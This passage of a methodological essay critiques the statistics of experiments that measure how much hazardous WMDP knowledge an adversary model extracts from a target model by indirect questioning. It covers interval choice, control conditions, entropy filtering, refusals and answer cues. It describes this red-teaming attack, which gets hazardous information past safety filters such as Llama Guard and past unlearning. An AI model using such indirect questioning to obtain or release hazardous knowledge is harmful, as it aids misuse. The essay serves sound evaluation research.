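The formulas for standard errors and t-tests rely on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, however the individual scores are distributed. Miller recommends these methods and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases, provided there are many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) study smaller question sets. They simulated right-or-wrong scores for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracies, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95 per cent of the time did so 92.5 per cent of the time. The intervals did worse with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

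The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points requires about 969 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual methods for benchmarks with thousands of questions but warn about samples of up to a few hundred, which is the range of leakage tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, and for a single accuracy also the *Wilson interval*, an older formula that works well with few questions. The choice matters most when the observed rate is 0 or 100 per cent. If none of 20 initially wrong answers becomes right after the exchange, the usual formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if leakage were impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 per cent. A provider who wants to claim that a model doesn't leak should report the Wilson interval.

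Their simulations don't cover IIL, which is continuous and lopsided. The central limit theorem approximation usually takes more questions to become accurate when scores are lopsided, so their figures probably understate the problem. Their simple formulas don't apply to IIL either. An evaluator could fit a hierarchical Bayesian model whose noise distribution has a long upper tail, but would have to check whether the result depends on the choice of distribution.

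Related questions further reduce the amount of evidence. In Miller's data from real benchmarks, accounting for groups of questions about the same text tripled one standard error. The WMDP questions were developed from stages of malicious projects, so questions about the same stage may leak together. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few questions, even Miller's correction for groups gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct ones.

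Evaluators can estimate the necessary number of questions before they start. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, Miller's formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference per question) / (true difference)².

The October 2024 results imply that detecting Mistral's difference of 0.16 would take about 480 chemistry questions, or about 240 with a paired test and a correlation of 0.5. WMDP contains only 408, and the experiment had 64, so a nonsignificant result was likely from the start.

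Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. For Mistral in biology, a difference had to be at least 0.49 to be significant. If the true difference were 0.30, every significant result in favour of the indirect way would overstate it by more than 60 per cent.

More recent guidance puts less weight on statistical significance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package, evalstats, that emphasises the size of a difference and its interval over the p-value. The package favours comparisons on the same items and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published as a draft for comment in January 2026, is broader and covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. Leakage studies could already follow the most useful part of this advice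 by publishing both confidences for every question and run, so that anyone could repeat the analysis with a better method.

### The conference version

The conference version has a much larger set of questions. Glukhov and colleagues kept every question that at least one of two filters flagged as dangerous, which gave 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. These include 69 per cent of all WMDP chemistry questions but 10 per cent of the biology questions. Chemistry therefore has 38 per cent of the weight in a plain average over the 744 questions, compared with 11 per cent in WMDP as a whole.

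The four target models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model called DeRTa with additional refusal training, and a version of Llama trained to remove hazardous knowledge. The adversary models were the two used earlier and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. Glukhov and colleagues report that the indirect method produced more leakage than the direct method across the target models and corrected a larger share of initially wrong answers.

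This is better evidence for the direction of the difference than the p-values from October. It isn't an independent replication, because the questions come from the same benchmark and two of the adversary models are the same. The researchers changed the filters, the sampling and the entropy threshold at once, so a change in average leakage between the two versions would be hard to attribute to any one of these changes.

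The new sampling method was *greedy decoding*, in which a model always chooses the most probable next token. The reason Glukhov and colleagues give is that high temperatures can weaken a model's safety training, because the model then produces text unlike the text it was trained on. Greedy decoding also makes repeated runs unnecessary, since the same prompt produces the same reply.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 1, averaging over many runs removes the run noise and leaves a variance of 1/12. At a temperature of 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the variance is 1/4 and more runs cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change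 the average score. When the probabilities run from 1/3 to 1, accuracy rises from 67 to 75 per cent.

When a leakage test uses greedy decoding, the average over these 744 questions does not vary between runs. But that average measures the leakage from the most probable replies, and a service that samples its answers may leak more or less.

The larger experiment also allows many more comparisons. The indirect way could be tested against the direct way 36 times, once for each combination of four target models, three adversary models and three subjects. If there were no real differences, about two of the 36 tests would have a p-value below 0.05. Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0014.

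A single mixed-effects model for all the data would be more useful, with terms for the way of questioning, the target model and the adversary model, and an effect for each question. The question effect matters even more here than in October. If each of the 744 questions appears in all 12 combinations of target and adversary, and the question effects and the remaining noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the overall average is 0.038. Treating all 8,928 scores as independent would give 0.015.

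### The target model with knowledge removed

In the most surprising result, Glukhov and colleagues report that leakage from the Llama model persisted after unlearning, although the model had lost most of its ability to answer WMDP questions. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so the last column counts only the part of the accuracy above that level.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
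|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, all questions | 0.660 | 0.375 | 70% |
| WMDP, biology | 0.819 | 0.442 | 66% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.637 | 0.537 | 26% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.562 | 0.299 | 84% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 0.824 | 0.760 | 11% |

Unlearning may remove the final answers but leave the surrounding knowledge from which an adversary model can work them out. Part of the result could also have a simpler explanation. The unlearning used data on biology and cybersecurity only, and the model kept most of its knowledge of chemistry. Chemistry accounts for 38 per cent of the leakage questions, so average leakage over all subjects could stay fairly high even if it had fallen sharply in biology and cybersecurity. Results by subject for this target model would show whether it did.

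Glukhov and colleagues also lacked the resources to tune the unlearning for this model. They used another model's settings, so the result may be weak evidence about unlearning done well.

"Held up" is also a claim that two averages are nearly equal, which a nonsignificant difference can't establish. The evaluator needs an interval for the fall in leakage and a limit, chosen in advance, on how large a fall would matter. Suppose average IIL is 0.40 with the original model and 0.38 after unlearning, and the standard error of the difference is 0.07. The interval for the fall runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so the data are consistent with a rise in leakage or with a fall of 40 per cent.

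The adversary model may also have gained from the consultation itself, whatever the target model knew, and only a control condition could test this.

### The entropy filter

Both experiments excluded questions whose initial entropy was below a threshold, which was 0.5 in the October version and 0.25 in the conference version. Glukhov and colleagues say this rule reflects realistic use and removes outliers. The published question counts include the excluded questions, so the averages may cover fewer questions than those counts.

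Outliers are a problem. If confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.9, the IIL is 0.9 × log 9,000, or 8.2 nats. The next table shows how much a few such questions can matter in an invented set of 100.

| Adversary model's start | Questions | p0 → p1 | IIL per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 80 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Confident and right | 15 | 0.98 → 0.98 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 0.0001 → 0.90 | 8.2 |

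The average over all 100 questions is 0.74, and the five questions that start with a confident wrong answer contribute more than half of it. The filter removes the last two rows and reduces the average to 0.42. But if the target model had failed to correct the five wrong answers, the full average would have been 0.33, and the same filter would have raised it to 0.42. Without the excluded questions, a reader can't tell whether the filter raised or lowered the average.

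Excluding questions that the adversary model answers confidently is arguably realistic, because people who feel certain don't ask for help. This is a fair reason to exclude the questions it gets right, but a weaker reason to exclude those it gets wrong. A malicious user with a firm false belief might correct it by accident while asking about something else, and that correction could be the most valuable thing the target model provides.

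The filter doesn't remove all the extreme scores. Suppose an adversary model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.0001 and splits nearly all the rest 60 to 40 between two wrong options. The entropy of this distribution is 0.67 nats, well above both thresholds, so the question stays in and can score 8.2. A lower limit on p0, applied to every question, would address such cases more directly.

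Filtering by entropy also means that the average describes leakage only on flagged questions about which a particular adversary model was unsure. Comparing the indirect way with the direct way is still fair for any one adversary model, because both use the same questions, but comparing adversary models with each other isn't, because each has its own set of excluded questions. In the conference version, Glukhov and colleagues found that leakage was lower on questions with higher initial entropy, and a regression on entropy predicted the averages by subject to within 0.04, except in biology, where the error was 0.1. This relationship might look different without the filter, which removes the low end of the entropy scale, where both the smallest and the largest gains are possible.

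Another problem is *regression to the mean*. Pupils with the worst marks on one test tend to do better on the next, even without more teaching, because their low marks were partly bad luck. Similarly, an adversary model that looks unusually uncertain in one measurement will tend to look more certain in the next.

Glukhov and colleagues read p0 from next-token probabilities, so repeating the prompt would give practically the same number. But they read the posterior from a longer prompt, and confidence can change with the prompt even if the added text contains no information. Suppose an adversary model usually has a confidence of 0.98 in the correct answer, but one prompt in ten lowers it to 0.60. The filter keeps the question only if the first prompt is one that lowers the confidence. After a useless transcript, the confidence returns to 0.98 nine times out of ten, and the average IIL is 0.43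 nats.

The reverse happens on questions where the model is usually wrong. If its confidence in the correct answer is usually 0.02 and rises to 0.40 with one prompt in ten, the average IIL after selection is −0.05. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average confidence doesn't change, yet the average IIL is 0.19, which is higher than the lowest average in the October table.

An evaluator can avoid selecting questions because of chance error in p0 by choosing them with one prompt and measuring p0 with another, such as one with the options in a different order. The evaluator should fix the threshold before anyone sees the scores, and report how many questions were removed and the average with and without them.

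## What the gain must be compared with

A before-and-after score compares an adversary model's confidence after reading a transcript with its confidence when it had only the question. Glukhov and colleagues describe the result as the marginal risk from the target model, beyond what the adversary model can do alone. But besides adding the target model's information, the transcript makes the prompt longer, gives the adversary model more computation before it answers, and includes cues from the adversary model's own questions. Confidence also varies from prompt to prompt even when nothing relevant has changed.

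The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In the July 2024 preprint, after consulting the target model, the adversary model gave 33 more affirmative answers than it gave alone, but 3 fewer than it gave after consulting a copy of itself.

### The effect of a longer prompt and more thinking

Meaningless text can improve a model's answers. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted filler, such as runs of spaces or full stops, into multiple-choice prompts. They read the answers from the scores of the option letters, as leakage tests do. Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and generally by less in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an adversary model in the leakage experiments, also improved with some kinds of filler. Beyond about 1,000 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between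 20 and 30 per cent in almost all cases, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

The position of the text also matters. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a Kimi model's accuracy at adding two recalled numbers rose from 27.3 to 35.6 per cent with 50 counting tokens between the question and the answer, but filler before the question didn't help. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that lists of animals, fruits or colours cut one model's accuracy at multiplication from 90.6 per cent to nearly zero, and that animal names also made it break the answer format. The strongest models seem less sensitive. *Think Fast* (2026) found almost no effect from up to 1,000 counting tokens, but repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. A transcript could help in the same way, because it often repeats parts of the question.

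Extra thinking can raise confidence more than it should. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer a general-knowledge benchmark either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning raised all seven models' confidence in the chosen option, and more so when that option was wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error grew from 0.11 to 0.28 and the quadratic score worsened from 0.51 to 0.60. Because IIL rewards overconfidence, thinking alone could produce a positive score. But the effect depends on the adversary model. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned.

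The adversary model's own questions can also influence its answer. Suppose the model is unsure about the capital of Australia and asks when the parliament in Canberra opened. The transcript now mentions Canberra several times but never Sydney, which may be enough to change its answer even if the reply is useless.

### Four control conditions

The simplest control replaces the transcript with unrelated text of the same length. Subtracting the control's gain from the transcript's gain removes the effect of a longer prompt. A real transcript from a question on another subject is a better control than random filler because it has the usual format and style. Filler can confuse the adversary model, which lowers the control's confidence and inflates the difference. Swapping transcripts among the questions also reproduces some of the noise between runs, which a fixed block of filler can't do.

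In the next control, the adversary model answers its own questions. Subtracting the resulting gain from the gain measured with the target model removes the effects of thinking, of cues in the questions and of knowledge that the adversary model had but didn't use when asked directly. The remainder is what the target model's answers added. Questions reused from the exchange with the target model may repeat something from its earlier answers, in which case the control includes part of the leak and the difference is too small. New questions written by the adversary model may contain different cues. It would be sensible to run both versions, and perhaps a third that measures the effect of the cues alone by keeping the questions and deleting the answers.

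The confidence gain from consulting a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge shows how much any fluent assistant would help by rephrasing the problem or supplying general background. Subtracting it from the target model's gain gives the best estimate of what the hazardous knowledge itself contributes. Such a model is hard to find. A smaller model knows less but also explains less well. The unlearned Llama model in the conference experiment comes closer, but it kept some of the knowledge, and its leakage persisted. Letting the adversary model answer its own questions would help to explain that result. If its confidence rose as much as it did with the unlearned model, the gain probably came from the consultation itself, but if it rose much less, the unlearned model was probably still providing information.

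Comparing the gain with the gain from a textbook or a web search tests whether the target model gives a user anything that public sources don't. Human trials use an internet-only group for the same reason. The evaluator should allow the same number of queries and the same amount of text in both conditions. A live web search could find the benchmark and its answer key, so a fixed collection of documents is safer.

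The target model can be compared with the textbook or added to it. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), a paper on machine-learning privacy, uses the second approach. It defines an adversary's gain from a source W, when another source W′ is already available, as

log(probability of a correct guess with W and W′ / probability of a correct guess with W′ alone).

This is closer to the position of a real user, who can read the textbook and also ask the model.

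### An invented example

The table below gives invented values for an adversary model's confidence in the correct answer to one question after it has read different things. The last column is log(p1/c), where p1 is the model's confidence after reading the target model's answers and c is its confidence in that row.

| What the adversary model reads | Confidence | Log gain, in nats | Target model's advantage, in nats |
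|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.20 | – | 1.28 |
| Unrelated text of equal length | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| Its own answers to its own questions | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Answers from a model without the knowledge | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Textbook | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Target model's answers | 0.72 | 1.28 | – |

The before-and-after gain is 1.28 nats, but the adversary model could have gained 0.59 nats by answering its own questions. A fluent model without the hazardous knowledge would have added about 0.1 more. The remaining 0.59 nats, less than half of the total, depends on the target model's knowledge.

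Compared with the textbook, the target model's advantage is only 0.18 nats. If the adversary model reads both and reaches a confidence of 0.78, the target model adds log(0.78/0.60), or 0.26 nats, for someone who already has the textbook. Someone worried about the model could report 1.28 nats and its provider could report 0.18, and both would be correct. Anyone who reports a gain should therefore state what it is compared with.

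Smaller differences also take more questions to detect. If the scores vary by the same amount in both comparisons, detecting a difference of 0.18 nats takes about 50 times as many questions as detecting one of 1.28 nats.

The last column doesn't depend on the starting confidence p0, because log(p1/p0) − log(c/p0) = log(p1/c). The starting confidence doesn't cancel with IIL, which is another reason to use the log gain for comparisons with a control, especially when p0 is unreliable.

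### Refusals in the baseline

An adversary model with safety training may refuse to answer a hazardous question even if it could answer correctly. If the evaluator counts the refusal as a wrong answer, p0 is too low. After reading a transcript, the model may treat the question as ordinary study and answer it, which raises the score even though the model has learned nothing from the transcript.

Suppose an adversary model refuses half of the questions before the exchange and 10 per cent afterwards, and is right on 60 per cent of the questions it answers both times. The measured gain depends on how the evaluator scores the refusals.

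| Treatment of refusals | Before | After | Log gain | IIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Count as a guess among four options | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Leave out | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the refusals gives the right result here only because the model refuses at random. If it refuses mainly the harder questions, the "before" average covers an easier set than the "after" average. The evaluator should then compare only the questions that the model answered both times and report how many were excluded.

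Renormalised next-token probabilities avoid explicit refusals. But if the option mass is low before the exchange and high afterwards, this suggests that the model was initially about to refuse, in which case p0 is unreliable.

Refusals can greatly inflate the measured gain. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models with safety training scored below chance when asked hazardous questions directly, because they refused so many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3 per cent. On four-option questions, a model that went from 3 per cent to random guessing would gain 22 percentage points without learning anything. The leakage experiments could have the same problem because they used questions that safety filters had flagged, which an adversary model with safety training is most likely to refuse.

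A control condition removes the effect only if the adversary model refuses equally often in the control and in the real run. The adversary model's own answers are a better control here than unrelated text because they look more like a real transcript. Even with equal refusal rates, a low p0 still distorts IIL. In the invented example, IIL is 0.71 nats higher for the target model than for the control that uses the adversary model's own answers. If refusals had reduced p0 from 0.20 to 0.05 and nothing else had changed, this difference would be 1.21 nats, while the difference in log gain would stay at 0.69.

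The best solution is an adversary model that doesn't refuse, because it stands in for a malicious user, who wouldn't refuse to answer their own question. The baseline should reflect gaps in the model's knowledge but not refusals.

### Designs from privacy research

Researchers who study leaks of private facts face the same problem, because a reader can correctly guess a fact that wasn't leaked. For *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which an AI assistant writes routine messages for an invented user. The assistant's memory contains records that indicate a sensitive attribute, such as a religion or an illness. Another model reads only the message and guesses the attribute. In the control condition, the assistant writes the same message without those records. The researchers subtract the rate of correct guesses in the control condition from the rate with the records.

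This is a cleaner version of the control with a model that lacks the knowledge, because deleting records from a prompt removes exactly the information in question, and no one can remove a subject from a trained model that precisely. Huang and colleagues also gave both conditions the same number of attempts. In each condition, they collected five messages per case and counted a leak if the reader named the attribute from any of them. A reader with a 4 per cent chance of guessing right by luck has an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, so a control with a single attempt would be far too low. Some of their results are negative because the control scored higher, and they kept these in the average. Replacing negative values with zero would create a positive average from noise.

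*Forced-choice tests* have a known chance level. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026), a model writes stories while holding a secret word it must not reveal. A reader sees two stories written with different secret words and must pick the one that matches a given word. Without a leak, the reader should be right 50 per cent of the time. Holtzman and West present each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first story cancels out. Their significance tests are two-sided, because a reader that is right much less than half the time is also responding to information about the secret.

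A leakage test has to measure the adversary model's confidence before the exchange instead of assuming a chance level of 25 per cent. Holtzman and West control which story goes with which secret, but the answer to a WMDP question is a fact that the adversary model may already have learned.

They also included a case with almost no leakage to check the method. Short jokes hardly varied with the secret, and readers' accuracy on them stayed between 46 and 55 per cent. An evaluator could add a similar check to a leakage test by including harmless questions about invented places. The evaluator would choose the correct options at random and not tell the target model which they are. Any average gain beyond sampling error would come from the method, for example an adversary model that becomes overconfident in random options.

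A threshold can be used to ignore small changes. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025), the adversary tries to raise its belief in some value of a private attribute by at least α. This rule alone would also count growing belief in a wrong value, so for indirect leaks the audit checks the guess against the truth. It also has the adversary predict the value several times from altered versions of the conversation, and records a leak only if the same correct guess appears in at least a share δ of the predictions.

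In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator could count a question as leaked if confidence in the correct option rises by at least 0.3 and the model chooses that option in at least 80 per cent of reordered versions. In the invented example, the target model (a rise of 0.52) and the textbook (0.40) would meet the first condition, but the adversary model's own answers (0.16) would not. The evaluator can then report the share of questions leaked, which is easier to explain than an average in nats. But the thresholds are arbitrary and hide smaller leaks. The evaluator also still needs a control, because a consultation without any hazardous information can raise confidence enough to meet the threshold.

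### A result for a pair of models

Even with good controls, the score applies only to a specific pair of target and adversary models. In the October 2024 experiment, the two adversary models got different scores from the same target model. Das and colleagues found that a leak was almost twice as likely with a 70-billion-parameter adversary as with an 8-billion-parameter one.

In those experiments the adversary also influenced what the other model said. Studies that give different readers the same text separate skill at reading from skill at questioning. Holtzman and West found that Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for DeepSeek. But on Llama 4's stories, Opus scored 77 per cent and Llama 4 scored 79 per cent, so a generally stronger model isn't always the better reader.

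A reader's training for the task can matter more than its size. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested two models as readers of the outputs of an assistant that held private facts. A general DeepSeek model had an advantage over chance of 0.058, while a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on outputs from the same assistant, reached 0.319. The gap is partly because the trained reader reported leaks more readily. When both had a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent, the trained reader found 14.0 per cent of the true cases and the general model found 8.2 per cent.

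A gain that remains after the controls and doesn't come from overconfidence is therefore a lower bound on what someone with the same starting knowledge could learn from the transcript, since a better reader might extract more. Stronger adversary models don't always score higher, because they often know more at the start. Suppose a weak reader goes from 0.25 to 0.40 in confidence, a better reader with the same knowledge from 0.25 to 0.80, and an expert from 0.75 to 0.95. Their log gains are 0.47, 1.16 and 0.24 nats, so the expert has the lowest score despite ending with the highest confidence.

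This makes it hard to compare studies from different years. If a 2024 study reports 0.3 nats and a 2026 study reports 0.9, the newer target model may leak more, or the newer adversary model may be better at extracting information from transcripts. An evaluator who has the old transcripts and both adversary models can separate these effects by giving each adversary model both sets of transcripts. Here are invented average log gains for such a test.

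| | 2024 transcripts | 2026 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 adversary model as reader | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2026 adversary model as reader | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With the reader held constant, leakage has risen by 0.1 or 0.2 nats. Most of the threefold increase in the published figures comes from a better reader. The remaining rise may still reflect better questions from the newer adversary model, so the evaluator would also have to run the old adversary model with the new target model to isolate the change in the target.

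The 0.7 in the table also matters for safety, because a newer reader gains more than twice as much from the same old transcripts. A low score in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that answers already given to users are harmless in 2026.

Such comparisons are possible only if researchers keep the transcripts and can still run the old adversary model. A closed model may become unavailable within months. Fairoze and colleagues collected results for two Grok models in April 2026 but had to leave both out of later tests because xAI retired them in May. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open adversary model and saving a copy of its weights. Running that model alongside a current one in every new study would make the results comparable over time.

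## Whether the questions measure hazardous knowledge

If a gain remains after every control, the target model's answers made the adversary model surer of the option marked correct. The gain counts as a leak of hazardous knowledge only if knowing that option is hazardous and the adversary model couldn't have become surer of it by guessing better. Both conditions are doubtful for WMDP.

### What a correct answer stands for

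Li and colleagues caution against reading a high WMDP score as a sign of danger, yet a leakage score counts each rise in confidence as harm. Their main evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge comes from 122 biology questions they kept private. Two open models had similar accuracy on the public and private sets, both before and after unlearning. But the same group wrote both sets in the same format, so any trick for guessing probably works on both. Unlearning also removes knowledge of a whole field, which lowers accuracy on both sets. A transcript may add only a single fact, such as the answer to one public question, and that need not raise accuracy on the private ones.

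The questions also vary in how hazardous the knowledge they test could be. In the first release, 130 of the 412 chemistry questions tested general knowledge of the materials. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,090 asked the model to interpret a given piece of code or network data. A target model that helps with such a question may be applying a skill to one snippet, and the adversary model may gain nothing it can use elsewhere. Li and colleagues say a low-skilled person could easily find most of the knowledge behind one group of biology questions online.

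### What a filter's flag adds

In their October 2024 experiment, Glukhov and colleagues used Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B both to select the questions and to screen the target model's inputs and outputs. This suits the claim that information can get past a filter, since the same filter flags the original question. But a flag is much weaker evidence that the answer is dangerous to know.

The number of questions classed as "dangerous" depends heavily on the filter. The October experiment used 3 per cent of the biology questions and 16 per cent of the chemistry questions. Glukhov and colleagues used two filters for the conference version, and the shares rose to 10 and 69 per cent.

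A filter with a modest rate of false alarms can also select mostly harmless questions. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions are hazardous, and the filter flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. It then flags 13.5 per cent of all questions, and only about 30 per cent of the flagged ones are hazardous.

Real filters can be about this imprecise. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a keyword list to find documents with potentially hazardous biology in training data. On a test set that included ordinary web text, the list caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were not targets. They accepted this because they preferred removing too much to removing too little, but false positives are a problem when a flag is supposed to certify that a question is hazardous. Llama Guard is a trained classifier and may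 do better than a keyword list, but to find out, experts would have to rate a mixture of flagged and unflagged questions without knowing which were which.

### Answering without the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. To check whether the models lacked that knowledge, they needed a test that a model without it would fail. WMDP was easy to guess. Always choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46 per cent of the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

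They then gave three larger models the four options without the question. The models scored 55, 51 and 50 per cent. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, probably did not rely on memory of the benchmark, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

All three models were right on 405 questions, or 32 per cent of the biology set. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 179, so the cues are concentrated in particular questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 to make a stricter subset of 868. The published percentages imply that the three models' accuracy without the question is about 34, 29 and 27 per cent on this subset. These figures make the subset look freer of cues than it is, because the questions were removed on the basis of the same three models' answers. A fourth model might still find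 cues in it.

The table shows how their own models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, did with the questions restored.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The stricter subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The unfiltered model scored lower when given the question than Llama 3.3 did without it. A model with very little knowledge could therefore score 50 per cent on the biology questions, so chance is the wrong baseline, even though that score is 25 points above it. The unlearned Llama model in the conference experiment kept an accuracy of 44 per cent in biology, slightly less than the longest-option rule achieves, so its remaining accuracy may not reflect any knowledge.

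But the 405 questions also measure some knowledge. The strong filter, which removed biology from the training data, cut accuracy on them by 24 points. It should have made little difference if models answered purely from superficial cues. Accuracy on the stricter subset fell by only 8.5 points, but as a share of the accuracy above 25 per cent, the losses are about the same, at 50 per cent for the 405 questions and 47 per cent for the subset.

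*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a model might answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question itself. Suppose the options are Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Sydney. A model may choose Sydney just because it looks like the odd one out. It may also infer that the question probably asks which city isn't a national capital, and answer from what it knows about Australia. This inference is legitimate in the sense that it uses the knowledge the question was meant to test.

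Balepur and colleagues separated the two cases by having three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a correct answer as a shortcut if the guessed question differed in meaning from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this reduced the apparent shortcut rate from 83 to 6 per cent. The correction may be too large, because a model that saw a question during training can also reproduce it from the options. They found 47 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions online. The judge that compared the guessed and real questions also agreed with a human annotator only 82 per cent of the time.

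They didn't audit WMDP, so we don't know how many of the 405 questions can be answered by inference and how many by shortcuts. But always choosing the longest option requires no biology and scores 46 per cent, so a good part of the problem comes from superficial cues.

The evidence for cybersecurity is thinner. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed facts from a model, retrained it on different facts from the same field, and checked whether accuracy on the removed facts recovered. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose (52 per cent) and in 1 of the 7 others (14 per cent). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.18. Sondej and Yang looked at length only after asking a Claude model to suggest patterns in the same data, so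 the result is a lead to follow up. Across all 28 questions, the longest option was correct 43 per cent of the time, close to the figure for biology, even though they had kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters.

Neither study covers chemistry, which supplied 38 per cent of the questions in the larger leakage experiment.

### How guessing distorts the gain

A cue in the options can make a real leak look small. Suppose the correct option is longer and more carefully worded than the others, so an adversary model starts with a confidence of 0.55 in it. If the transcript then reveals the answer and confidence rises to 0.95, the log gain is 0.55 nats. Without the cue, the model would have started at 0.25 and gained 1.34 nats from the same transcript. The entropy filter removes only the cases in which the cue has pushed the model's confidence in one option close to 1.

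The opposite error occurs when the model uses the cue only after reading some text. A page on the general subject may prompt it to compare the options more closely, or to discard two that don't fit the vocabulary. Its confidence in the correct answer then rises, although the page neither contains nor implies the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false biology. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. They speculate that the text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit cues in the questions. The parallel is loose, because training changes a model's weights, unlike reading a transcript. Practice with the question format seems to matter less than familiarity with the concepts. When they trained two of their models on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from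 another benchmark, accuracy on the stricter subset rose by only about 2 points.

An invented example shows how much this could affect a leakage score. An adversary model initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four options. It then reads a useless transcript and begins to favour the longest option, which is correct 46 per cent of the time. A cautious model assigns 0.46 to that option and 0.18 to each of the others, while an overconfident one assigns 0.97 and 0.01.

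| | Correct option is the longest | Correct option is not the longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model, log gain | 0.61 | −0.33 | 0.10 |
| Cautious model, IIL | 0.28 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Overconfident model, log gain | 1.36 | −3.22 | −1.11 |
| Overconfident model, IIL | 1.32 | −0.03 | 0.59 |

The overconfident model's average IIL happens to equal the figure that Glukhov and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B in biology with indirect questioning. Guessing could therefore produce a score of that size, though this doesn't show that their result came from guessing. The cautious model's average log gain is positive even though the log gain is a proper score, because an option's length does help predict the answer key. This error is a harder problem because a better formula can't remove it.

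An evaluator can check whether gains come from real information or from a preference for long options by averaging them separately for questions whose correct option is the longest and for all the others. Real information should raise confidence in both groups, whereas a preference for long options raises it in the first group and lowers it in the second. Anyone with the pairs of confidences from an old experiment could run this check without querying a model again.

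A closer control condition would help with cues other than length. The adversary model could read a transcript about a different question in the same field, instead of one on an unrelated subject. This transcript would use the field's vocabulary and should let the model eliminate the same options. An evaluator would have to check that it doesn't contain the answer.

Using the stricter subset is the most direct remedy, but it leaves fewer questions. If guessable questions are as common among the flagged questions as in the whole biology set, the 126 in the conference experiment would shrink to about 86, and the 35 in the October experiment to about 24. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the standard errors would grow by about a fifth.

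Rewriting the wrong options would keep more questions but could introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues examined MMLU-Pro, for which language models wrote extra wrong options. By their automatic checks, the share of questions with implausible wrong options rose from 7 to 17 per cent, and the share with more than one correct option from 10 to 22 per cent. A second correct option is especially harmful in a leakage test, because a truthful transcript can then lower confidence in the option marked correct.

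### Saturation

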